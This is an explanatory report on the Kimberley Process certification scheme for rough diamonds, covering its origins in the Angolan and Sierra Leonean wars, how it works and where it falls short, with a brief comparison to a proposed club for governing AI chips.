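# The Kimberley Process as a closed trading club, and whether AI chips could be governed the same way

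## What is the Kimberley Process, and in what sense is it a closed trading club?

The Kimberley Process is an arrangement among governments for trade in rough diamonds, meant to stop rebel armies from paying for their wars with them. Since 2003, each member government has certified the rough diamonds that leave its territory and barred trade in them with any country outside the scheme. The Kimberley Process dates its origins to May 2000, when southern Africa's diamond-producing states met in Kimberley, South Africa, while United Nations sanctions were failing to keep rebel diamonds off the market. The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) has 60 entries: 59 states and the European Union, whose 27 members bring the number of countries to 86. The total was the same when the members met in New Delhi in December 2026.

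### From the mine to the jeweller

Most large diamond mines are pits or tunnels in kimberlite, the volcanic rock that carried the stones up from deep in the Earth. The mining company crushes the ore, picks out the diamonds with X-ray machines and grease tables, sorts them by size and quality, and sells them in parcels under contract or at auction. Petra Diamonds, which has mines in South Africa, describes this sequence in *The Value Chain*. Other stones come from artisanal diggers, who work with little or no machinery. Human Rights Watch put their share of gem-quality diamonds at about a fifth in its 2018 report *The Hidden Cost of Jewelry*.

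Between the mine and the cutter, rough diamonds pass through dealers in Antwerp, Dubai, Mumbai and Tel Aviv, who sort the parcels again, combine them and sell them on, sometimes several times over. Producers can also mix stones before the dealers receive them. When Human Rights Watch looked at the trade, the two largest producers, Russia's ALROSA and De Beers, pooled stones from several mines before selling them, and the De Beers mines were in four countries.

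According to the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026), mines produced 98.8 million carats of diamonds in 2025, worth $9.2 billion (a carat is a fifth of a gram). Participants recorded exports of 264 million carats in the same year. Leaving aside changes in stocks, the average carat therefore crossed a border between two and three times before being polished.

Cutters then shape and polish the stones. More than 90 percent of the world's diamonds pass through workshops in India, where the industry directly employs over a million people, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The polished stones go to jewellery makers and then to shops. The United States accounted for 53 percent of demand for natural diamond jewellery in 2025 and India for 12 percent, according to De Beers figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India Is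 Second Largest Natural Diamond Jewellery Market*.

The table shows the main countries' roles in the 2025 rough diamond trade, in millions of carats, from the Kimberley Process summary. A dash means the country was not among the five largest in that column.

| Country | Main role | Mine output | Rough imports | Rough exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Miner | 31.5 | – | 29.8 |
| Botswana | Miner and trader | 15.5 | 6.3 | 22.1 |
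| Angola | Miner | 15.2 | – | 17.1 |
| Canada | Miner | 14.1 | – | – |
| DR Congo | Miner | 8.9 | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Trader | – | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| European Union | Trader | – | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| India | Cutter | – | 106.1 | – |
| China | Cutter and consumer | – | 16.4 | – |
| United States | Consumer | – | – | – |

The number of carats a country produces or trades is a poor guide to their value. When producers are ranked by value instead of carats, Namibia, with $721 million, replaces the Democratic Republic of Congo in the top five. The United Arab Emirates, which has no diamond mines, exported nearly as many carats as it imported, but its exports averaged about $104 a carat, compared with $78 for its imports. Sorting and traders' margins could both explain the increase, and the published totals do not separate them.

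The Kimberley Process covers only part of this chain. Its obligations begin in the mining country, where the government must run controls that keep conflict diamonds out of exports. The scheme's founding document, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), only recommends that governments license mines and diggers. The certificate is first used when a parcel is ready for export. It names the country where the stones were mined, but not the mine. For a mixed-origin parcel, which holds stones from two or more countries, it does not have to name the countries either.

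The scheme covers only rough diamonds, including those that have been sawn, cleaved (split along the grain) or bruted (ground roughly into shape) but not polished. The Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* confirms that polished diamonds need no certificate. A factory in India can therefore ship finished stones to New York without one, and the scheme no longer covers an illicit stone once a smuggler has had it polished.

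For the rest of the supply chain, the World Diamond Council, the industry's representative body, runs a voluntary substitute called the System of Warranties. Under it, sellers of polished stones and jewellery state on each invoice that the goods are conflict-free, according to *The Kimberley Process* by the Antwerp trade body AWDC. Human Rights Watch objected in 2018 that the warranties rested on suppliers' assurances, with no independent monitoring.

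### What counts as a conflict diamond

The founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict against legitimate governments, as described in UN resolutions. Nearly every phrase in the original wording narrows what the scheme covers.

"Rough diamonds" excludes polished stones. It also excludes laboratory-grown ones, because the document defines a diamond as a natural mineral.

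Most criticism of the definition is about the phrase "used by rebel movements or their allies". If a recognised government's soldiers or private guards kill for control of a mine, that does not make its output conflict diamonds. Human Rights Watch called the definition "indefensibly narrow" and gave two examples. In Zimbabwe, army brigades went into the diamond fields between 2008 and 2014 to secure revenue for the army and senior members of the ruling party. In Angola, activists accused soldiers and private guards of torture and killings in 2015. The scheme authorised exports from both countries. A government apparently falls under the definition only if it is the ally of a rebel movement. The drafters had the example of Liberia, whose government the Security Council had sanctioned along with rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone. Diamonds from Russia, the largest miner, also fall outside the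 definition, whatever they contribute to the war in Ukraine.

The words "to finance conflict" mean that the test covers where the money goes but not what happens to miners and their neighbours. Child labour, forced labour, torture, poisoned rivers and evictions have no bearing on whether a parcel gets its certificate. The Belgian research institute IPIS, in *Civil society calls on Participants to take their responsibility*, listed systematic violence and abuse by public or private security services among the things the scheme ignores.

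The conflict must also be "aimed at undermining legitimate governments", but armed groups fight each other as well as the state. In November 2016 two factions of the Seleka, a rebel coalition in the Central African Republic, fought over the roads to the diamond mines around Kalaga, according to a resident who spoke to Human Rights Watch. Read literally, the definition might not cover money spent on that battle.

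The last part of the definition refers to UN Security Council resolutions that remain in effect, or similar later ones, and to a General Assembly resolution of 2000. The scheme therefore doesn't have to judge for itself who is a rebel and which government is legitimate. But this probably makes it somewhat dependent on UN politics, because stones from a new rebellion do not clearly qualify as conflict diamonds until a UN body has described the problem, and each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. The definition has not changed since the scheme began, and the New Delhi meeting again ended without agreement on a wider one, as IDEX Online reported in *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

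### Who takes part and who decides

The scheme, which is not based on a treaty, binds its participants through their own national laws, according to *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013) by the civil society organisation IMPACT. One such law is the EU regulation, which allows rough diamonds to enter or leave the Union only through seven designated authorities, including Antwerp, according to the Kimberley Process' *European Union* page. Governments hold the duties, and the scheme "places no direct responsibility on companies" (Human Rights Watch, 2018).

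A participant is a state, or a regional body such as the EU, that applies the scheme and may trade rough diamonds with other participants. The official list also notes that the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has met the minimum requirements. This recognises Taiwan's controls without listing it as a participant alongside China.

Only participants make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The main observers are the World Diamond Council, the Civil Society Coalition, the Diamond Development Initiative and the African Diamond Producers Association. Observers have no vote, but they have influence because industry and civil society sit in all the working groups and committees, where much of the scheme's business takes place, as the World Diamond Council points out.

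The chair changes every year, and the vice-chair normally moves up. India held the chair in 2026, Ghana takes over for 2027 and Armenia follows in 2028. The succession does not always run smoothly. The United Arab Emirates chaired in 2024 and agreed to stay on as "custodian chair" for 2025 (Kimberley Process, 2024).

All participants and observers meet once a year in the plenary, which makes the scheme's decisions, and again at a smaller mid-year meeting called the intersessional. The New Delhi plenary drew 51 of the 60 participants. It adopted four decisions, as IANS reported in *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). All four were administrative: how to fund the secretariat until 2029, its budget for 2027, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia.

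Specialised groups do the work between plenaries, and the Kimberley Process lists their tasks on its governance page. The Working Group on Monitoring checks how participants apply the rules. In 2026 it completed six reports on review visits, the routine inspections that members make of one another. Another group checks the trade statistics for anomalies. There is also a technical group of diamond experts and a group for artisanal and alluvial mining (alluvial diamonds lie in river gravels and similar deposits). The Committee on Participation and Chairmanship handles applications to join and advises the chair when a participant falls short of the requirements.

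For most of its life the scheme had no staff of its own. Members of the World Diamond Council paid for and ran its administrative services for almost 11 years, so a regulator of the diamond trade depended on diamond companies for this work. A permanent secretariat opened in Gaborone, Botswana, in 2024. Its functions are "strictly administrative", according to the Kimberley Process' *KP Secretariat* page. Its first executive secretary is Bojun Tang, who earlier led China's delegation to the scheme.

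### The two parts of a closed trading club

A closed trading club is a group of states that trade a regulated good with one another under common rules and refuse to trade it with outsiders. The Kimberley Process is closed in this sense, but membership is open to any applicant willing and able to meet its requirements. India, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Lebanon all belong.

Such a club sets a standard that its members must meet, and its members refuse to trade with anyone else, which gives outsiders a reason to join. It needs both rules. If the diamond countries had adopted the standard but kept buying from everybody, rebels would have sold through whichever neighbour had no controls, and that neighbour would have gained business at the expense of the countries that paid for controls. If they had refused to trade with outsiders but set no standard for one another, the result would have been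 an ordinary embargo, and a rebel stone would have needed only one careless member to get in.

A country has a stronger reason to join when the club's share of the market is larger. Let *T* be the yearly profit that a country makes from trading the good, *s* the share of that profit that depends on club members, and *c* the yearly cost of meeting the standard. A country that cares only about money and cannot redirect its lost sales gains by joining when *sT* is greater than *c*. For rough diamonds *s* is close to one, because a mining country outside the club would have hardly any lawful buyers. India, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and China took 93 percent of the carats that participants imported in 2025. That figure leaves out trade among non-members, but there cannot be much of it, because the Council of the European Union noted in 2002 that the negotiating countries and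 traders already represented "practically all international trade in rough diamonds".

A member tempted to cheat faces the same calculation, provided it believes the others would shut it out. Because membership belongs to the state, suspending a country takes away the export market of all its mines, including the careful ones.

People who work on AI governance look at this model because advanced AI also depends on a physical good that crosses borders. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, and compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply, whether the user owns or rents them. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the states that host those companies could attach conditions to chip sales. A certified-compute club, which is still only a proposal, would be a group of states that supplied AI chips, or access to them, only to members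 whose facilities met agreed rules. Its leverage would come from most countries' need for chip suppliers, whereas the Kimberley Process relies on diamond-mining countries' need for customers.

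## Why did governments and diamond companies create it?

Before the Kimberley Process, the UN Security Council tried to stop rebels from selling diamonds by imposing bans one country at a time. It banned uncertified stones from Angola in 1998 and Sierra Leone in 2000, and banned Liberian stones in 2001. Smugglers kept selling because they could take diamonds across a border and get papers from another country. Governments turned to certifying the whole trade after this became obvious and campaigners had made the diamond companies fear for their reputation.

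### Angola and the first diamond embargo

UNITA, Jonas Savimbi's rebel movement, lost Angola's election in September 1992 and went back to war. Foreign powers had backed both sides during the Cold War, and as their support declined, UNITA came to depend on the diamond fields it held. In *A Rough Trade* (1998), the British campaign group Global Witness estimated that diamonds earned UNITA at least $3.72 billion between 1992 and 1998. Estimated revenue peaked at $700 million a year in 1996 and 1997, then fell to $200 million in 1998, after UNITA had withdrawn from areas such as the lower Cuango valley. Global Witness acknowledged that these were rough figures for a hidden business.

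The UN Security Council banned sales of arms and fuel to UNITA in 1993, and in 1997 it barred senior UNITA officials from travelling and ordered the movement's offices abroad to close. It did not restrict diamonds until June 1998, when *Security Council resolution 1173 (1998) on the situation in Angola* required all states to freeze UNITA's funds and prohibit direct or indirect imports of Angolan diamonds without a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. The ban took effect on 1 July.

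Five months later, Global Witness found that the certificate requirement had changed the smugglers' routes more than the volume of their trade. Only Angolan diamonds needed a certificate. Stones from anywhere else needed a customs declaration and some supporting paperwork, so a dealer with UNITA diamonds only had to claim they came from another country.

Zambia mined almost no diamonds, but it was one place where traders could get export papers for them. A buyer paid about $100 for a year's gemstone licence, then bought stones in a border town or walked into Angola for them. The Geological Survey valued the parcel, the mines department authorised the export, and the diamonds left as lawful Zambian goods. "Basically all diamonds here are Angolan," an official told the investigators. In Antwerp, the Belgian government's import experts each had to check about thirty parcels a day, and they were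 generalists who often failed to recognise Angolan stones. Even the genuine Angolan certificate was hard to verify, because it had no printed name under the signature and Angola had not given Belgium a list of the people entitled to sign.

Global Witness criticized De Beers most sharply. The company sold about 80 percent of the world's rough diamonds through its London sales arm, and it bought stones on the open market to stop a surplus from pushing down prices. In its annual report for 1992, De Beers boasted of buying "some two thirds of the increased supply from Angola". UNITA held most of Angola's diamond areas for much of the 1990s. De Beers answered that it had no arrangement with UNITA and that a buyer in Tel Aviv or New York could not tell where a stone came from. Other traders told Global Witness that they often could, at least when a parcel had not been mixed.

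### The Fowler Report

In January 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's sanctions committee on Angola, began pressing governments to enforce the ban. Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN, described his early moves as a reaction to the Global Witness report. That May the Council set up a panel of ten experts to find out who was breaking the sanctions. The panel's findings are in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000), which most people call the Fowler Report, although the panel's chair was the Swedish ambassador Anders Möllander.

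The panel's members visited nearly 30 countries. Fowler and two panel members also interviewed UNITA defectors in Luanda, with no Angolan officials in the room. The panel used only information that more than one trusted source confirmed. It required direct evidence and two further sources before naming a political leader.

The panel found that UNITA used diamonds as money. When it bought arms, the broker brought his own valuer, who agreed a price with UNITA's experts for parcels of diamonds worth $4 million to $5 million each. UNITA's leader, Savimbi, also gave diamonds to presidents, and the movement kept its savings in them because sanctions could freeze its bank accounts.

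A former UNITA representative testified that he handed President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo a "passport sized" packet of diamonds. Togo gave UNITA end-user certificates, in which a government declares itself the final buyer of a weapons shipment, and normally kept a fifth of each shipment. In Burkina Faso, President Blaise Compaoré's office provided escorts when UNITA's envoys came to meet dealers from Antwerp. Mobutu Sese Seko had offered similar help in Zaire until his overthrow in 1997. The panel concluded that authorities "at the highest levels" in Burkina Faso and Rwanda had violated the diamond sanctions.

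The panel criticized Belgium nearly as harshly. Antwerp handled almost 80 percent of the world's rough diamond trade, and the panel thought its "extremely lax controls" might encourage illegal dealing. A diamond task force that the Belgian government and the industry had set up in 1999 had never met. Dealers known in the trade to be buying from UNITA had faced no penalty. People in Antwerp often said the controls were lax because stricter rules would drive traders to another city. Belgium could not remove that fear by acting alone, which is a large part of the case for common rules.

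Angola's own controls were no better. Almost anyone in the country could legally own and sell diamonds, and the licensed companies' agents worked on commission, so they had little reason to ask where the stones came from. Some of UNITA's stones therefore left Angola with official certificates. This showed that the certificates in any future scheme would be only as reliable as the checks behind them.

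The panel recommended sanctions against governments that had deliberately broken the embargo. For traders who had done so, it recommended criminal penalties and a worldwide industry blacklist. It also said that anyone holding rough diamonds without proof of legal origin should forfeit them, and it proposed a conference of experts to design controls that would follow diamonds from their source to the trading exchanges. The Security Council took up the conference proposal on 18 April, according to a United Nations (2000) press release, and southern Africa's producers met in Kimberley the next month. Fowler had warned in the United Nations' *Chairman of Security Council's Angola Sanctions Committee Briefs Council* (2000) that cut-rate suppliers would "re-emerge from under the rocks" once public attention moved elsewhere.

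### Sierra Leone and Liberia

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) had been fighting in Sierra Leone since 1991, in a war that killed more than 75,000 people. In January 2000 the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada (later renamed IMPACT) published *The Heart of the Matter*, a study of how diamonds had fuelled that war. Neighbouring Liberia had trained the RUF and acted as its banker, and it supplied weapons in return for diamonds.

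The study's most effective evidence was a comparison between the quantity of diamonds West African countries could mine, or said they had exported, and the quantity Belgium recorded as arriving from them. Anyone could have made this comparison from the trade statistics.

| Country and period | At the African end, in carats | Recorded in Belgium, in carats |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1998 | 8,500 exported | 770,000 |
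| Liberia, yearly average 1994–98 | 100,000–150,000 mining capacity | over 6 million |
| Ivory Coast, average 1995–97 | industry closed in the mid-1980s | over 1.5 million |

Belgium's figures were so inaccurate because the Diamond High Council, which recorded them, listed the last country to export a parcel as the parcel's origin. The High Council monitored imports on the government's behalf, and it was also the industry's lobby.

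Sierra Leone had never mined much more than two million carats in a year, so most of those six million must have come from elsewhere, and the Liberian figure therefore does not measure what the RUF earned. The study reported that some "Liberian" diamonds came from as far away as Russia and Angola. Owners who did not want to explain where their stones came from had been labelling them Liberian.

In May 2000 the RUF took 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. The Security Council responded in July with Resolution 1306, which banned all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone and asked its government to start a certificate of origin. Stones with that certificate could then be sold abroad. The Mail & Guardian's *UN Bans S Leone Diamond* (2000) reports that the vote was 14 to none, with Mali abstaining, and that France secured an 18-month limit. Sierra Leone shipped its first certified parcel in October. In 2001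 Resolution 1343 extended the ban to Liberia's diamonds. JCK's *UN Security Council Extends Ban on Sierra Leone Rough Diamonds* attributes this to the Liberian government's alleged links to the RUF.

### Why embargoes on single countries failed

Each of these bans depended on a diamond's declared country of origin, which a smuggler could change. A customs officer in Antwerp could enforce an embargo on a parcel from Zambia only if he could prove by looking at the stones that they were Angolan. After the bans were extended to Sierra Leone and Liberia, smugglers could still declare other countries. *Hard Currency* (Dietrich 2002) lists the Republic of the Congo, Burundi, Tanzania, Namibia and Zambia among the countries that had profited from diamonds mined in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Republic of the Congo alone had exported hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of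 diamonds over two decades. Governments that profited from this trade had little reason to look closely at what crossed their borders.

Later UN investigations found that UNITA was still selling diamonds. One panel concluded that the sanctions had pushed its trade "deeper underground", but that it had still smuggled out at least $100 million of diamonds in a year, according to the Mail & Guardian. SouthScan's *New Report Casts Doubt* (2001) reported that in October 2001 investigators put all diamond smuggling from Angola at more than $1 million a day, with at least a quarter of the revenue going to UNITA. Global Witness' *Diamond industry still funding Angolan civil war* (2001) put the yearly total at $420 million, or 5 percent of the world's rough diamond trade. A quarter of that is about $105 million, so the estimates agree.

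Estimates of UNITA's later diamond income are well below the $700 million of 1997. The embargo can't explain the whole fall, because UNITA had also lost much of its territory, but it probably did make the group's diamonds harder to sell. The Fowler panel heard a good deal of anecdotal evidence that UNITA was getting lower prices after De Beers stopped buying almost all Angolan stones in 1999.

In December 2000, Bangladesh's delegate argued at the UN General Assembly that one country's certificates would do little to stop the trade in conflict diamonds, however secure they were (United Nations, *General Assembly Urges States to Implement Measures*, 2000). Sierra Leone had just introduced its certificate, but the rebels still held the best diamond areas and smuggled the stones out through neighbouring countries.

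The alternative, which Global Witness had asked for in 1998, was to require a certificate for every rough diamond. A smuggler who carried Angolan stones into Zambia would then need a Zambian certificate that importers accepted, and Zambia would have to explain how it was exporting diamonds when it had hardly any diamond mines. But this could work only if nearly all the producing and trading countries joined, so each large country could bargain over the terms.

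### What each side wanted

Botswana, Namibia and South Africa had peaceful diamond industries and a lot to lose from a consumer boycott. Partnership Africa Canada had already suggested that a consumer campaign might be necessary, and shoppers were unlikely to distinguish Botswana's diamonds from Angola's. In the 2000 debate, South Africa's delegate stressed that conflict diamonds made up only about 4 percent of the market. Nigeria's delegate quoted a De Beers figure of 10 to 15 percent for stones from African war zones, which may also have included diamonds from government-held mines. The producers wanted a certificate that would separate their diamonds from the rebels'. In 2002 Botswana called the scheme's success a matter of life and death for southern Africa, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*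 (2002).

The companies had similar reasons. The political scientist Malaquias valued the world's rough diamond output in 1999 at $7.2 billion and retail sales at close to $56 billion. Much of the difference depended on shoppers continuing to see diamonds as tokens of love, an idea De Beers was spending nearly $200 million a year to promote. Conflict stones, at 4 percent of the market, were worth less than $300 million before cutting, while a boycott that reduced retail sales by 5 percent would have cost the trade $2.8 billion. Regulation would cost De Beers little, because it had nearly stopped buying in Angola and its own mines were in countries whose governments could easily certify their output. Regulation might also keep some cheap competing stones off the market.

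The industry still wanted regulation that used paper certificates and left most of the policing to governments. It adopted a resolution against conflict diamonds at a congress in Antwerp in July 2000 and formed the World Diamond Council, which soon had a law firm drafting model legislation for governments. In September the president of the Gemological Institute of America told a congressional committee in Washington that there was no practical scientific method for finding a diamond's country of origin. Global Policy Forum's *Kimberley Process* contrasts this claim with Global Witness's work on identification. Paper certificates avoided the dispute because they relied on records kept from the mine onwards.

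Importing and processing countries disagreed about how strict the controls should be. India wanted an arrangement built on national schemes and warned against burdening legitimate trade. Its delegate told the Assembly that "diamonds did not kill people" and that weapons did. Russia feared that hasty measures would destabilise the market, and Australia asked for consistency with World Trade Organization rules. The United States called the response so far "weak and inadequate". France, speaking for the European Union, raised the possibility of an international body to monitor the trade. Speaking for itself, France also asked for a wider definition that would cover diamonds from parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo under foreign military occupation. Egypt wanted an international convention.

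Even some of the accused countries supported the resolution. Burkina Faso co-sponsored it, and its delegate said that nobody could be accused of illicit trafficking while there was no certification mechanism.

Campaigners wanted the strictest controls. Global Witness had called for independent experts to examine diamonds as well as their certificates, and for traders who dealt in UNITA's stones to face confiscation and heavy fines.

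### The price of agreement

The talks that began in Kimberley moved to Pretoria in September 2000 and to London in October, where 36 countries agreed to pursue an international certification scheme. On 1 December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea without a vote. The resolution's text came from the Kimberley talks and already contained most of the concessions.

The UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (Resolution 55/56, 2001) called for a scheme based "primarily on national certification schemes" that met common minimum standards, which was India's position. Arrangements to ensure compliance had to respect "the sovereignty of States", and the measures were not to place an undue burden on governments or industry. The resolution did not include an international monitoring body or a convention. Occupied territories, an issue France had raised, appeared in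 the preamble as a separate problem, outside the definition of conflict diamonds. Campaigners gained a place in the talks, but the resolution left out independent examination of diamonds, as well as the sanctions on governments and the blacklist of traders that the Fowler panel had proposed.

Avoiding a treaty probably saved years, because dozens of legislatures would have had to ratify it. If a major trading centre had delayed, smugglers would still have had a market there in the meantime. The drawback was that each participant's own officials had to enforce the rules, so a government with weak border controls would be certifying its own exports.

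Making decisions by consensus fitted the same bargain. The scheme needed India, Russia, Belgium and the African producers to join at the same time, and none of them was likely to let the others outvote it on an industry so important to its economy. A veto removed that risk, but it also let any member government hold up a decision about its own conduct.

Negotiators spent 2001 and most of 2002 on the details. In November 2002, at Interlaken in Switzerland, 52 governments adopted the scheme, after the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended. Global Policy Forum called the scheme "seriously flawed from the beginning" and blamed the industry's "voluntary self-regulation". That criticism fits the companies' own warranties better than the certificates, which governments enforce by law. The certificates' weakness was that governments had kept almost all the power to judge their own enforcement.

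## How do the certificate and the ban on trade with outsiders work?

A Kimberley certificate is a numbered government document that travels with a sealed package of rough diamonds from one member country to another. The importing country should let the package in only if another member has issued a valid certificate for it. The founding document, which the Council of the European Union reprinted as an annex to its 2002 regulation, states this rule and the ban on trade with outsiders in a few lines each. Much of the practical detail is in a list of recommendations, which governments agreed only to take into account "where appropriate".

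### One shipment from the mine to the importer

Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds diamonds in river gravel, and they are eventually sold to a dealer in Antwerp. Under the recommendations, the digger, the local buyer and the exporter all need licences. The buyer and the exporter also record each day the names of the people they dealt with and the amount and value of the diamonds, and they keep these records for five years. The government is only required to have "a system of internal controls" designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, and it chooses the system itself.

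The exporter takes the stones to the exporting authority, the office that validates certificates for the government. Each certificate has a unique number with the exporting country's two-letter code, dates of issue and expiry, and the names of the exporter and importer. It also gives the number of parcels, their weight in carats, their value in US dollars and, if all the stones come from one country, that country's name.

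The certificate's standard wording is that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. This is a statement about procedure, and the words "conflict-free" do not appear. An official in Freetown who has never visited the mine can honestly sign the certificate if the paperwork is in order. Examining the stones would seldom show where they came from, because scientists have still not agreed on the best test of origin, as the Kimberley Process acknowledges.

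The authority then seals the stones in a tamper-resistant container. The U.S. Department of State's *Kimberley Process Rough Diamonds* (2010), a leaflet for traders, explains that the packaging must show if anyone has opened it. Ordinary courier packaging and resealable plastic bags do not qualify.

The founding document also recommends that the exporting authority e-mail the parcel's details to the importing authority, so that a forger would have to fake a message from a government office as well as a certificate. Practice varies, even within the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Trading with the European Union (EU)* (2021), the offices in Lisbon and Idar-Oberstein send full details of every export. Prague sends only the certificate's number and date, and Antwerp, by far the most important diamond centre of the four, sends details only to countries that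 have asked for them.

In Antwerp, the importer cannot get the parcel through customs until one of the EU's designated offices has verified it. Officials check that a participant has validated the certificate, that the seals are unbroken and that the certificate clearly matches the consignment. They can open every container or select some based on risk. If everything is in order, they confirm the import within ten working days.

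If officials find something wrong with a parcel of diamonds, they must detain it and may not simply send it back. The European Commission calls this a strong deterrent. A smuggler who could recover a rejected parcel would lose little more than the freight charge and could try again at another port. Officials can release a parcel if the mistake was innocent and has been corrected.

Finally, the importing authority confirms receipt to the exporting authority, giving the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight and the names of the two traders. If Sierra Leone gets a confirmation for a certificate it never issued, it has discovered a forgery. If it never gets one for a certificate it did issue, the parcel may have gone somewhere else. A 2011 decision by the members allows importing countries to send these confirmations as a monthly spreadsheet, so a dealer could sell the stones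 or have them polished before anyone notices a problem.

Forged certificates are a problem, and the Kimberley Process has published warnings about fakes in the names of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola, Malaysia and Ghana. The EU's certificate is hard to copy because it has watermarked security paper and inks that react to bleach, and the regulation recommends having a banknote printer produce it. But every participant designs its own certificate, and according to a World Diamond Council newsletter, customs agents have complained that the variety makes counterfeits harder to spot. The EU therefore gives its offices specimens of other countries' certificates, stamps and signatures. Belgium lacked this kind of reference for Angola's certificates in 1998.

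### The ban on trade with outsiders

Under Section III(c) of the founding document, no participant should allow rough diamonds to be "imported from or exported to a non-Participant". The ban on imports keeps out stones that no member has certified. The ban on exports is less obviously necessary, since a stone leaving the club has already passed its checks. It probably exists to pressure trading and cutting countries to join, because they have no mines and would lose their supply of stones if they stayed outside.

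The rule has an exception for parcels in transit, which the founding document defines as passage across a country on a journey that begins and ends elsewhere. A participant on the route does not have to check certificates or confirm receipt, provided its authorities ensure that the parcel leaves unopened and in the same state as it arrived. The definition also covers passage through non-participants, so a sealed parcel that stops at an outsider's airport on its way from Angola to India does not count as an export to that outsider. Under the EU's version, the parcel must be on its way to another participant with its original container and certificate intact.

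Without this exception, airports along the route would have to process parcels that nobody there was buying. But it also means the authorities at the destination have to rely entirely on the seal to tell whether a parcel was tampered with on the way.

### How national laws make the rules binding

The founding document's operative part begins "recommend the following provisions", and nearly every rule in it, including the ban on trade with outsiders, is worded as something participants "should" do. IMPACT (2018) describes joining as a political commitment to pass laws that meet the minimum standards. The scheme has no legislative or judicial authority in any member country, as the World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process* points out. A trader caught with uncertified stones has therefore broken a particular country's law, and that country's courts handle the case.

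The EU regulation replaces "should" with "shall be prohibited". The Council adopted it in December 2002 but suspended its import and export controls until all participants could agree on a common start date. Starting early would have meant refusing stones from countries that did not yet have certificates.

The US *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) requires the President to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond not controlled through the scheme. The President can waive the ban for a country, for up to a year at a time, if that country is taking effective steps to implement the scheme or if a waiver is in the US national interest. The act is in effect only while a World Trade Organization waiver or a UN Security Council decision covers the ban.

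| | Founding document | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the ban | Participants "should" | Trade "shall be prohibited" | The President "shall prohibit" |
| Who handles export certificates | An authority chosen by each participant | Offices chosen by member states | Private licensees issue them and the Census Bureau validates them |
| How long importers or officials keep certificates | 3 years | 3 years | 5 years |
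| Penalties | "Dissuasive and proportional" | Set by each member state; must remove any profit | Civil fine up to $10,000; criminal fine up to $50,000 and up to 10 years in prison |

National laws also determine who counts as an outsider. Under US law, the Secretary of State identifies which states and customs territories are participants. In the EU, the European Commission amends the list of participants, using information from the scheme's chair and other participants. When the scheme expels a country, the expulsion affects traders only after each government has updated its own list and told its customs officers.

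Some participants may have been slow to stop trading with outsiders. In October 2007, Global Witness' *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* compared the scheme's membership with UN trade statistics and found $10.2 million of recorded rough diamond trade between participants and non-participants from 2004 to 2006. Most of it was with Congo-Brazzaville, which the scheme had expelled in July 2004. Several participants reported nearly $8.3 million of trade with that country in 2005 and 2006.

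Clerical errors could explain part of this. Global Witness noted that officials might have confused the Republic of Congo with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is a member, or entered "MX", the code for Mexico, when they meant "mixed". Even if all of this trade was illegal, the three-year total was only about 0.03 percent, by value, of the rough diamonds that participants imported in 2006. Members seem to have obeyed the ban on open trade with outsiders fairly well. These figures don't include smuggled stones, which can enter the scheme more easily by other routes.

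### Weak points in the chain

The first weak point is at the diggings. An inspector can compare a fenced mine's exports with the company's rough count of the carats it produced last month, but thousands of diggers working along a river leave no such record. If a buyer brings stones across the border from a country at war and records them as local purchases, the exporting authority has little to check his records against. Global Witness reported that smugglers were taking Venezuelan diamonds into Brazil and Guyana, where they entered the legal trade. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, a statement written with other civil society groups in November 2025, criticises the scheme for assuming that a government can vouch for all the diamonds in its territory once it has passed a law and designated an authority.

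Artisanal diamonds can be traced, but this is still unusual. In June 2026, Antwerp's trade body held the first international sale of artisanal diamonds from the Democratic Republic of Congo with a full record of their origin, according to Diamond World's *AWDC Conducts First International Sale of Traceable Artisanal Diamonds from Congo* (2026).

If a banned stone gets a member's certificate, later checks may not catch it. Antwerp's trade body once announced the seizure of a parcel that had come through Dubai from the Central African Republic, whose diamonds the scheme had banned. The chairman of the Dubai Diamond Exchange told JCK that the parcel had reached Dubai from the Democratic Republic of Congo with a valid certificate, and that nothing about the certificate had raised questions. According to him, the Antwerp authorities said the trader was known to deal in Central African goods and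 the stones matched the "digital footprint" of that country's diamonds. If he was right about the certificate, Antwerp caught the parcel because it had information that the certificate did not contain.

Free trade zones, which a country treats as outside its customs territory for import duties, are another concern. The scheme applies there because its definitions of import and export cover any part of a participant's territory. But the only specific guidance is a recommendation that the designated authorities process shipments to and from the zones. India has set up special zones to bring rough diamond trading closer to its factories. Its commerce secretary said in November 2026 that stones traded there would remain subject to Kimberley rules, according to IANS.

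Trading centres can also distort the value on a certificate. *Pointing the smoking gun on trading centres*, in the trade magazine Jewellery Business, describes diamonds arriving in Dubai and leaving at "inexplicably higher prices". A company can sell stones cheaply to its own affiliate in Dubai and take the profit there, which leaves less for the African country to tax. The certificates for both journeys can be valid, since each gives the value declared for that journey. Such pricing doesn't necessarily finance rebels, but it makes the dollar values less useful for spotting smuggled stones.

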